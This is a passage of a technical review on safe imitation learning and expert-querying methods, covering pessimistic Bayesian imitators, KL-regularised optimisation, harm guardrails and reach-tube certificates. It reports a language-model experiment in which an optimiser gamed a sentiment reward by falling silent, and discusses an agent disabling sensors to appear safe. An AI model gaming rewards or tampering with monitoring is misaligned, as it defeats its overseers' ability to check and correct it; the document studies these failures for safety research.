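The constant s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Since θ³ is never more than 1, the learner could query on 4.8 × 10¹⁵ consecutive steps without violating Theorem 1. At five decisions a second, that would take about 30 million years.

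Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only if p is less than roughly e^(−17,000,000), a decimal with more than seven million zeros after the point. A cruder argument gives a better bound here. The factor 1 + θ is never more than 2, so the event's probability at most doubles with each step. Over 1,000 steps, this gives a bound below 1 whenever p is under about 10⁻³⁰¹. That threshold is also too small to be useful for driving, but Theorem 5 gives the better bound only after about 10¹⁶ steps.

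The only guarantee that still holds is for events that the expert would never cause, whose probability under the learner is at most 1 per cent. To lower that bound to one in a million, the designer would have to set α to 10⁻⁸, which would multiply s by a trillion.

The inequality behind Theorem 5 could be more useful than the theorem. If the query probabilities over the rest of a run add up to no more than 5, the event's probability grows by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. The learner computes these probabilities itself, so an engineer could in principle keep a running total and return control to the expert permanently when the total reaches the limit. The bound would still require the true policy to be in the top set.

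### A travel agency in simulation

Cohen and colleagues also ran the learner on a toy problem. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she chooses yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1. The learner's list contains all 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own, so a client who always wants a star leaves at the first restaurant without one.

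With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner queried the employee about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. On most steps no client needed anything and all hypotheses agreed, so a better comparison is with the roughly 12,300 requests for a restaurant, of which the employee handled about 4 per cent. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the corresponding constant in Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem gives almost no idea of how often such a learner will ask.

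The minimum rule explains much of the success. As long as the top set includes a hypothesis in which the client always wants a star, the minimum for every restaurant without a star is zero, and the learner cannot recommend one by itself. A hypothesis needs very little weight to block a recommendation in this way. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading hypothesis gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22 for the second client. The learner used 0.11 because a rival with about one four-millionth of the weight was still in the top set.

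Even with no losses in twenty runs, the chance that a run loses a client could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The problem is also easy, because the true policy is on the list by construction and the requests arrive at random whatever the learner recommends. Since the learner's errors cannot lead it into unfamiliar situations, the runs test the query rule but not the compounding errors that make imitation dangerous in driving.

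### An expert who is not on the list

Requiring the true policy to be on the list is a form of realizability, which Sekhari and colleagues also assume, and it fails here in the same way. If every hypothesis treats a snow-covered junction like a wet one, the learner drives on without asking the expert, who would have slowed to walking pace.

A longer list of hypotheses makes realizability more believable. The list could contain every program that runs in linear time, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. A policy whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. α must be smaller than that, so the constant s exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with pure demonstration and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This works well if most wrong hypotheses soon make a bad prediction, but poorly if each of them departs from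 the expert at only one moment, because the demonstrations then eliminate them one at a time.

The designer also has to choose α without knowing w, the weight of a policy that nobody can write down. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w but offer no general way to estimate w. If α is too large, the guarantee in Theorem 2 no longer holds, and if it is much too small, the learner asks for far longer than necessary.

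Theorem 5 also assumes fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the expert reacts to whether the learner or the expert chose the earlier actions. This assumption fails if other drivers cut in front of a car because they can see that a computer is steering it. It also fails if the expert's attention wanders after an hour without a query, which is the situation a successful learner creates. The expert must also act within the step in which the query arrives, which lasts a fifth of a second at five decisions a second.

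Of these assumptions, realizability is the hardest to meet, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it is infeasible in many settings. They think it plausible that the learner would still avoid a bad event if the best approximation on its list of hypotheses rarely caused it, but they leave the question to others. Bengio and colleagues make limited progress on the simpler case of independent samples from a fixed distribution. If the truth is missing from the list, the posterior settles on the hypotheses closest to it, measured by how well they predict the data on average. But mispredicting the expert at one junction in a million barely affects that average, even if the mistake is dangerous at that junction.

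### An agent that assumes the worst

The minimum rule came from earlier work on an agent that pursues rewards instead of copying. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps a posterior over models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined posterior probability reaches β, then follows the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

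Such an agent would avoid anything new, so it also has an expert to ask, whom Cohen and Hutter call a mentor. At each step it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the expert from its posteriors, and calculates the value the expert would get in that world. It asks the expert if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. The agent therefore asks when the expert might do much better, whereas the imitator asks when it doesn't know what the expert would do.

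Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its expert and that the query probability goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. Their safety theorem covers any event that has not yet happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent's own action ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is now the prior weight of the true model of the world.

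The constant c is the weight of a second model relative to the true one. The second model matches the true model until the event happens and gives no reward from then on. Observations made before the event can't distinguish the two, so the second model stays in the set if β is high enough. Any plan that leads to the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls the expert.

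The theorem's main attraction is that the designer never has to define the event, but the β required still depends on how complicated the event is. If describing it takes 30 bits of program, c is about one in a billion. With w = 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 per cent then requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹³. An engineer who can't describe the event has no obvious way to know how small c is. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the expert has scraped a parked car, it no longer limits the risk that the agent will scrape another, although it still applies to more specific events that have not occurred, such as hitting a cyclist.

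With enough pessimism, the agent also probably never takes an action that its expert would never take, but it can still behave quite differently from the expert. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the expert tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. That is an improvement here, but when an agent departs from its expert to earn more reward, its safety depends on how accurate the reward is in the cases that pessimism does not cover.

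### Optimising close to an imitator

Language model developers combine imitation and reward in another way. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of the new policy's probability to the base model's, taken over the actions the new policy takes. If the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted human, an action the human never takes would carry an infinite penalty.

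*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an imperfect copy can fail to restrain the optimiser. Suppose the human never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.0005 because it can't rule the action out. The imitator is still a very good copy by the usual measure. A policy that matches the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the human is infinite.

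The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses include every computable policy. For any event that has not yet happened, each hypothesis has a counterpart that agrees with it until the event and maximises the reward afterwards. If the counterpart needs 20 more bits of program, it has about a millionth of the original's weight, and no data gathered before the event can reduce that ratio. When the event occurs, the optimiser can adopt the reward-maximising behaviour. It incurs a one-time penalty of about log(1,000,000), or 14, and almost none after that. More training data barely help, because new events keep occurring and the simplest of them become more complicated extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues cite developers of self-driving cars, who keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets do not contain.

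The hypothesis that misleads this optimiser is built in the same way as the gloomy one that protects the pessimistic agent. Each matches a more ordinary hypothesis until something new happens, so no earlier evidence can rule it out. The optimiser averages its hypotheses, so a single one can add an action that the expert would never take, whereas the pessimistic agent takes the minimum, which lets a single hypothesis veto such an action.

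Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and limited its total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 over the conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With the limit of 20, the teacher learned to fall silent, so the student did too. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent added little afterwards. The policies with the limit of 10 moved towards the same behaviour with less success. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the base model's conversations beat those produced under the limit of 20 in 89 per cent of cases and those produced under the limit of 10 in 85 per cent.

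A budget of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering students with silence in even that share of real conversations, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can amplify a simple behaviour that the imitator has not ruled out. The theorem also depends on the best-rewarded behaviour generally being simple. Silence happened to be both simple and best rewarded in this experiment, which doesn't show that the two generally go together. Another limitation is that Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

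The problem they describe comes from the optimiser. At least two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, worry much less about imitators without one. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they dispute six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would pose a risk of extinction.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the minimum rule from 2022 as the base policy. If the true policy is in the top set, this base never gives an action more probability than the expert does, so any policy within a given KL budget of the base is also within that budget of the expert. Sometimes no policy fits the budget, and the system then has to decline to act or call a human.

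### Harm as the thing to predict

Bengio and colleagues apply the top set directly to harm. Their hypotheses are theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities within the top set exceeds a limit. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action. The guarantee no longer depends on the expert being safe, but someone has to supply data about harm.

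They tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes and ends the game if a payout is too high. An agent that prefers high payouts therefore has to avoid the highest ones. There were 1,024 possible theories about the payouts, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem's guarantee applies only for α below 1/1,024. At values that low, the guardrail prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it seldom blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages the predicted harm over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

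The record of harm creates a further difficulty, because one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the sensors register it. While the sensors work, the two theories make identical predictions, so no data can separate them. An agent that disables a sensor would look safe under the second theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small α keeps both theories in the top set until the first failure. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

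### Computing the top set

None of these methods yet runs on a realistic problem with its guarantees intact. Cohen and colleagues could do exact calculations with half a million hypotheses because the travel-agency problem splits into twelve independent features. A list of all short programs doubles in size with each bit added to the maximum length, and the learner would have to update every program's weight. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues still described a tractable approximation as an open question, so they could not test their remedy on a language model.

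Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to sample plausible theories from the posterior, so that the slow computation happens before deployment. They expect the top set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior itself. The guarantee depends on finding the most alarming plausible theory, which a sampler may seldom produce. The network's errors would also need a safety margin, and an agent that learns to earn reward might find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

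Experimenters often use a small ensemble of neural networks as a rough substitute for the posterior. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to rely on it when a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of hypothesis. Networks with the same architecture and training data may well make the same mistake, and the learner would then not query because the networks agree.

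## Theorems for a learner that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the learner can't see any difference between them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Trying an action shows where it leads, but by then the learner cannot go back. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner that guesses wrong can lose almost all the reward it could have earned in the run.

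Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake. Some reset the learner at intervals. Others judge it only from the state it has already reached, so a learner in Hell does perfectly, since no action there is better than another. Fewer papers give the learner a safe policy or a list of forbidden actions at the start. The remaining option is to let the learner ask an expert, whose answer to one query would solve the problem.

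The Bayesian learners of the previous section ask the expert when their hypotheses disagree, which requires a posterior that nobody can compute for a realistic problem. A learner can instead ask when its current situation is too far from any situation where the expert has already answered.

### Accurate answers or none

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that must recognise when it doesn't know the answer. An adversary picks a target function from a known class and presents inputs in any order. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within a set tolerance or say "I don't know", after which it observes the output, possibly with noise. The run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must stay below δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also be bounded. *Online Learning with Abstention*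 (2017) describes this as a case in which a wrong answer incurs infinite loss.

Without noise, a learner of this kind needs few "I don't know" replies to learn a linear function. Suppose the cost of driving along a road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The learner has seen a road with features (1, 1, 1) that costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) that costs 1. By subtraction, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The two known roads don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), so the learner outputs "I don't know". Each such reply brings a new independent equation, so a function with d weights needs at most d of them. With noisy observations, Li and colleagues' bound is on the order of d³ divided by the fourth power of the tolerance. For three weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 270,000 replies before constants and logarithms, compared with 3 in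 the noise-free case.

Other simple classes can require many "I don't know" replies even without noise. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe a situation, and the expert brakes for exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that a learner that must never be wrong could have to say "I don't know" 1,048,575 times, because each "don't brake" rules out only one combination. A learner allowed one mistake never has to say it, because it can choose not to brake until the mistake reveals the right combination. They also prove that for any class with that many possible rules, allowing one mistake reduces the worst case to about 1,450 replies, though this doesn't help if the one mistake kills someone.

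The braking problem is hard because an answer about one combination gives no information about the others, and because every mistake is equally bad. Learning would be easier if answers carried over to similar situations and a mistake made by relying on a similar situation did little harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) derive both properties from one assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

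### The chance of surviving the run

A catastrophe in the model is any irreparable harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. At each step t, the learner observes a situation x and either acts or queries the expert, whose action it then takes. The payoff μ(t, x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the expert's product minus the learner's.

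The aim is for this total difference to vanish as T grows, whereas online learning usually aims for the average regret per step to vanish. The learner never observes the payoffs, because when a car gets through a junction, the learner can see that it survived but not how likely it was to survive. It learns only from the expert's answers.

The expert follows a fixed policy, E, that need not be optimal. The assumption, called local generalization, is that for any two situations x and y,

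|μ(t, x, E(x)) − μ(t, x, E(y))| ≤ L·‖x − y‖.

Both payoffs are for acting in the present situation, x. One is for the expert's action in x, and the other is for an action borrowed from y. If y is 2 metres away and L is 0.001 per metre, borrowing changes the chance of survival by at most 0.002. The distance can be measured in any encoding of the situation as n numbers, and the algorithm doesn't need to know L.

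This requirement is strong wherever the expert switches from one action to another. For example, an expert driver approaching a junction coasts up to some point and then brakes. The situations just before and just after that point are centimetres apart, so coasting and braking must be almost equally safe in both. That is plausible for braking slightly late, but much less plausible when a traffic light turns from green to red, which changes only a few pixels of the camera image.

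### Why rare queries can fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, even with local generalization, a learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if its query rate goes to zero. On the hardest problems, the learner is almost certain not to survive, even though the expert is certain to.

The proof places situations at random on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action has a payoff of 1 throughout. The wrong one has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, falling slightly towards the middle as steeply as L permits. Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, so the right action can change from one section to the next without violating the assumption. The expert's answer in one section therefore gives the learner no information about the right action in any other.

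The number of sections must lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. The learner can ask in every section if there are fewer sections than queries. With as many sections as steps, the dips are so shallow that, for L = 1, even a learner that is always wrong survives with probability above 60 per cent. The proof sets the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps.

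For a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1, this gives about 31,600 sections. The learner has to guess in at least 30,600 of them and takes the wrong action about 484,000 times. Each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 126,000, but together they reduce the chance of survival to about 2 per cent. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, the chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

The theorem divides the problem into more and finer sections as T grows, so it does not describe a single world in which every learner eventually fails. If the number of sections stayed fixed, the learner could ask once in each and then stop. The result depends on allowing the expert's behaviour to be arbitrarily complicated.

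### Combining a list of policies with a memory

The positive result requires the expert's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. With two possible actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. The learner replaces the class with a finite list of policies, at least one of which closely matches the expert, and gives them equal weights.
2. At each step, it queries the expert with a small fixed probability, however familiar the situation is. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
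3. If it has not queried, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
4. It searches its memory for the nearest situation in which the expert took the same action. If that situation is further away than a threshold r, the learner queries and stores the answer.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The search in step 4 covers only situations in which the expert took the action that the chosen policy proposes, so if the expert braked in every similar situation and the policy proposes accelerating, the learner asks.

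The weights limit the number of wrong proposals. The memory limits the regret from each one to L·r, because the expert took the same action within distance r. The total regret is at most the product of the two limits. For n = 1 and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, there are about 100 wrong proposals and r is 1/10,000, so the regret is about 1 per cent, and the learner makes about 100,000 queries. In general, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a query goes to zero.

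Most of these 100,000 queries are the random ones in step 2, and only about 10,000 come from unfamiliar situations. The algorithm needs the random queries because it adjusts its weights only when it makes one.

The length of the policy list makes the algorithm impractical to run. In this example, the algorithm may need 410,000 policies if the class's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, is 1, and about 10⁵⁶ if it is 10.

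### How complicated the expert may be

The proof requires one of two conditions that theorists already use for online learning without catastrophes. One is that the Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner sees the right answer after each step. Suppose an expert brakes when the distance to the junction falls below some threshold, and a sensor reports one of 1,023 distances. The adversary asks about the middle distance, declares the learner's answer wrong, and repeats this with the remaining range. It can force 10 mistakes this way. If the distance can be any real number, the adversary can keep halving the range forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

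If the dimension is finite, the situations may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary who watches the learner.

The other condition combines a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension with smooth inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of actions. It is 1 for the braking thresholds, because at any single distance some threshold policies brake and others coast, but none brakes at the farther of two distances and coasts at the nearer. If the expert instead brakes only between two unknown distances, the dimension is 2.

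Smoothness prevents the adversary from halving the range forever. A distribution is σ-smooth if it gives no set of situations more than 1/σ times the probability that a fixed baseline distribution gives it. Suppose the baseline is uniform over 100 metres of road and σ is 0.01. The probability that the car is in any particular centimetre is then at most 1 per cent, so the adversary can't position it precisely enough to keep halving the range.

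Smoothness allows the distribution to change at every step and respond to everything the learner has done, so it covers shifts caused by the learner's own errors as well as sudden changes in the weather. But it limits how new a situation can be relative to the baseline. If 0.1 per cent of the baseline is snow, a week of nothing but snow requires σ to be 0.001 or less, which multiplies the 2024 bound on regret by at least 1,000. Smoothness rules out any situation with zero probability in the baseline. With a uniform baseline, it also fails if the car's present position exactly determines its next one, because all the probability falls on a single point.

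Neither condition allows the expert's policy to change, so the person who began wiping the whiteboard in a zig-zag would violate the model. The danger of each action can change over time, though, as long as local generalization holds.

With one-dimensional inputs, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm can handle braking thresholds without assuming smoothness. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the expert once in each, and reuses the answer. After using an interval a certain number of times, it splits that interval in half. If the line runs from 0 to 1 and the expert's action changes at most K − 1 times, the learner makes at most 5g queries and its regret is at most 2LKT/g², where g is a number the designer chooses.

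For a million steps, K = 2, L = 1 and g = 31,600, the learner's chance of survival is at most 0.4 percentage points below the expert's, and the learner asks on at most 16 per cent of steps. This is a useful guarantee for a run of about 56 hours at five decisions a second, but only if a single number describes everything relevant about the situation. It is consistent with the impossibility result, in which K can be as large as the number of sections.

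### From survival to reward

A learner can avoid catastrophe without being useful, as a parked car avoids crashes, so Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to learners that must also earn rewards. The learner and the expert start in the same state and complete separate runs, and regret is the difference in their total expected rewards. If the expert soon reaches a state that earns 1 per step forever and the learner gets stuck in one that earns 0, the regret is nearly T, the number of steps.

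The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. **From constant to occasional labels.** Take any algorithm that predicts the expert's actions well when it receives a label at every step. Give it labels only on a random sample of k steps on average. Its bound on mistakes then grows by a factor of at most T/k. For example, if it would make at most 10 mistakes with full labels, 100,000 labels over a million steps keep the expected number of mistakes to 100 or fewer.
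2. **From prediction to survival.** Add the memory check from the earlier algorithm, so that the learner asks in unfamiliar situations. Each remaining mistake then costs at most L·r.
3. **From survival to reward.** The algorithm stays the same, but local generalization now applies to the states that an action leads to. An action borrowed from a situation at distance r may change the probability of any set of next states by at most L·r. Over the whole run, these changes add up to a small total, so the learner's distribution of states stays close to the expert's. Since each step's reward is at most 1, the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on regret in survival.

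The last reduction also matters for safety. If a crashed car stays crashed, then the closer the two distributions are, the less the learner's probability of having crashed by any given step can exceed the expert's.

### The cost of dimension

To balance queries against regret, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r to T^(−1/(n+1)). After the first reduction, the number of mistakes is on the order of T/k, or T^(1/(2n+2)). Multiplying this by r gives a survival regret of T^(−1/(2n+2)), and multiplying the survival regret by T gives a reward regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Their final theorem has this exponent and a logarithmic factor.

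Average regret therefore falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving it requires T to grow by a factor of 2^(2n+2), which for n = 10 is 2²², or about 4.2 million. The bound on the query rate falls at the same speed. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Factor by which T must grow to halve average regret | Steps until the query rate is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 64 | 1 million |
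| 5 | 4,096 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 10²² |

At five decisions a second, 10²² steps would take about 60 trillion years.

Learning is slow because the learner has to collect answers all over the space of situations. Covering a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.1 takes about 10 points, but covering a ten-dimensional cube the same way takes about 10 billion. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for problems in which every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. This suggests that irreversible mistakes don't cause the slowness.

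These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a learner that encounters only a small part of the space may need far fewer answers. The algorithm starts with no demonstrations, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could improve the bounds significantly.

### Danger that looks familiar

The theorems allow any encoding of situations that satisfies local generalization, as long as the learner can compute the distance to the nearest relevant situation in its memory. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped once a spot exceeded 3 mm, an encoding that used size alone would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar, when a better encoding would place them far apart.

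Such an encoding always exists. One could add the expert's action as an extra coordinate and space its values so widely that situations with different actions are never close, so that an action borrowed from a nearby situation is always right. But to compute these distances, the learner would already have to know what the expert would do, which is what it is trying to find out. Assuming that the learner can measure distances may therefore amount to assuming that most of the problem is already solved.

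The result for rewards depends especially heavily on a suitable encoding. Where an expert first turns the wheel, the situations just before and after can be arbitrarily close together, but turning and driving straight on still lead to different next positions. No finite L therefore satisfies the assumption at that point in ordinary coordinates.

In practice, an engineer would probably use the internal features of a trained neural network. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that these features satisfy local generalization. A network trained to copy a driver tends to keep what helps predict the driver's recorded actions. If the recordings contain no black ice, the faint visual difference between ice and wet asphalt doesn't help, and the network may give both the same features. The distance between the two situations is then zero, even though the safe speeds are very different, so no value of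 L can satisfy the inequality. The memory check doesn't trigger a query, and the learner takes the icy bend at the speed the expert used on a wet one. A random query might still prevent an accident, but in the one-dimensional example above, the learner queries at random on only about a tenth of steps.

A network can also be too sensitive. If its features change greatly whenever a shadow falls across the road, the learner will query too often. This wastes the expert's time but does not cause this kind of accident.

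Plaut and colleagues prove that the other conditions are not enough without local generalization. In their example, situations are again uniformly distributed on a line, and the expert takes a different action in one short, hidden section. The VC dimension is only 2, but any departure from the expert's action is fatal. With a million steps, 1,000 queries and a line divided into about 31,600 sections, the learner has about a 3 per cent chance of finding the hidden section by asking. It will encounter that section about 32 times on average, so its chance of surviving the run is also about 3 per cent.

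Plaut and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They compared its need for exact distances to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains an open problem with statistical limits of its own. Even with one, an engineer would need to know L to calculate how safe the learner is. L depends on how likely a catastrophe is after an action the expert did not take, so the engineer can't estimate it from recordings of the expert. Measuring it on the road would mean trying those actions, and a simulator can help only with the dangers its designers included.

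## Certificates that rest on a model of the dynamics

The memory check in the previous section depends on a constant, L, that engineers can hardly measure without trying dangerous actions. For a vehicle, they often have a model, an equation that predicts its motion under any control input. They can use the model to calculate the effects of untried actions and turn a limit on the learner's errors into a limit on where the vehicle can go.

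### A band the car cannot leave

Suppose a single number, x, describes a car's state: its distance in centimetres from the centre of the lane. At each step, the expert's steering removes a fifth of this distance, and then the wind moves the car by w, which is never more than 2 centimetres in either direction:

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w(t).

A car that starts at the centre can be at most 2 centimetres off after one step, 3.6 after two and 4.9 after three. Each of these ranges is a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) defines a reach-tube as a series of such sets over time. The car's reach-tube widens towards 10 centimetres from the centre but never exceeds it, because the steering brings a car that is 10 centimetres off back to 8 before the wind adds at most 2.

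If a learner steers with errors that displace the car by up to 1 centimetre per step, those errors act like extra wind and raise the limit to 15 centimetres. If the kerb is 20 centimetres away, the car won't hit it however long the drive, and no expert has to be on call. This guarantee requires the learner's errors to stay within 1 centimetre throughout the band, but the demonstrations mostly cover its middle.

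The band is also much wider than most drives need, because it allows for wind that blows at full strength in the same direction at every step. If the gusts are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the car's offset has a standard deviation of only about 1.7 centimetres. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) criticise worst-case analysis for this reason in *L1-DRAC* and prefer to bound probability distributions. They also note that a fixed limit on disturbances excludes Brownian motion, a standard model of random disturbances with no maximum size.

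### A tube as the query rule

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., 2025) uses a reach-tube to decide when the expert should take over. It computes the tube from the expert's runs before training, using a program from *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner et al., 2022).

GoTube starts with a ball of initial states and simulates runs from random points on its surface. Sampling the surface is enough because the method requires smooth deterministic equations, under which the states furthest from the central run always come from there. At each time, the program multiplies the largest distance between a sampled run and the central one by a safety factor, such as 1.1, to get the tube's radius. It also estimates how quickly this distance can change between neighbouring starting points, and adds samples until it reaches the desired confidence that no run leaves the tube. On a simple car model, the tubes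 from three older tools with deterministic guarantees blew up after about 20 seconds because their safety margins accumulated. GoTube's tube was still narrow after 40 seconds, at 99 per cent confidence.

LazyDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's. TubeDAgger modifies LazyDAgger by replacing this classifier with the tube.

1. At each step, the system measures how far the current state is from the tube's centre at that time, as a fraction of the tube's radius.
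2. If the fraction exceeds an upper threshold, the expert takes over, and the system records the expert's actions as labels.
3. The expert keeps control until the fraction falls below a lower threshold, which prevents rapid switching.

This rule doesn't measure the learner's uncertainty. It gives the learner control inside the tube and the expert control outside it, regardless of how well the learner has learned to act in that state. The expert steps in only after the state has left the tube, so training is safe only if there is enough room between the tube and any danger for the expert to recover.

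Lemmel and colleagues first tried the method on a two-dimensional navigation task with walls. The learner and expert together earned a steady reward throughout training, which they present as evidence of safety. They then tested the method on four simulated bodies, with trained programs as experts. The table gives the average number of handovers between learner and expert before the learner could do the task alone. EnsembleDAgger bases its handovers on an ensemble's uncertainty.

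| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 536 | 109 | 84 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 | 0 | 0 |
| Single pendulum | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |

TubeDAgger has fewer handovers than LazyDAgger, with reductions ranging from 23 per cent on the ant to 100 per cent on the double pendulum, but the difference on the ant is well within the variation between runs. The paper's appendix gives different handover counts without explanation, including only 10 for TubeDAgger on the ant. Fewer handovers may not mean less work for the expert, who may stay in control for a long time after each one. A separate count of expert actions, in unexplained units, is higher for TubeDAgger than for either rival method on the ant and the half-cheetah.

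TubeDAgger's final reward on the half-cheetah was about 15 per cent below EnsembleDAgger's, but EnsembleDAgger used five times as many parameters. In one set of half-cheetah runs, the reward was about 7,300 with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 and about −340 with thresholds of 0.9 and 1, although Lemmel and colleagues say that their method needs no threshold tuning for each task.

### "As safe as the expert"

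Lemmel and colleagues propose checking the finished policy by computing a second tube from the learner's runs. If this tube contains all the learner's runs with probability p, and each of its sets lies inside the expert's set for the same time, they call the learner as safe as the expert with probability p. They report no results from applying this check to their trained learners.

The probability p must cover the whole run, whereas GoTube's confidence level refers to the largest deviation at a single time. Lemmel and colleagues set that level to 80 per cent for the expert's tube, which allows a failure probability of up to 20 per cent at each time step. Added together, these reach 100 per cent after five steps, so a useful probability for the whole run would need a further argument.

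Staying inside the expert's tube also doesn't guarantee that the learner is as safe as the expert. For the driver who passes a pillar on either side, a single ellipsoid around both routes includes the pillar, so a learner can hit it without leaving the tube. The method's optional check for overlap with known unsafe states would catch this if an engineer had listed the pillar as unsafe.

The tube also depends on time, so a car that waits ten seconds for a pedestrian falls outside the sets computed for those times, even if it is where it should be. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge this problem of time alignment. They add that the method reduces to behaviour cloning if the tube is too narrow and stops training too early if it is too wide.

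### Learning how the expert corrects

On a calm day, the expert in the one-dimensional example stays at the centre of the lane and hardly steers, so a clone can match its actions perfectly without learning to remove a fifth of any offset. To address this, *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Taylor series imitation learning, which also matches the expert's derivatives, or how its action changes when the state changes slightly. The simplest training loss adds the largest error in the action and the largest error in its first derivative along the expert's path.

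Suppose the learner's steering moves the car 0.1 centimetres too far at the centre of the lane and removes 15 per cent of any offset instead of 20. Without wind, the car follows x(t+1) = 0.85·x(t) + 0.1 and settles about 0.67 centimetres off centre. If the learner removes none of the offset, the same error moves the car another 0.1 centimetres off centre at every step, without limit.

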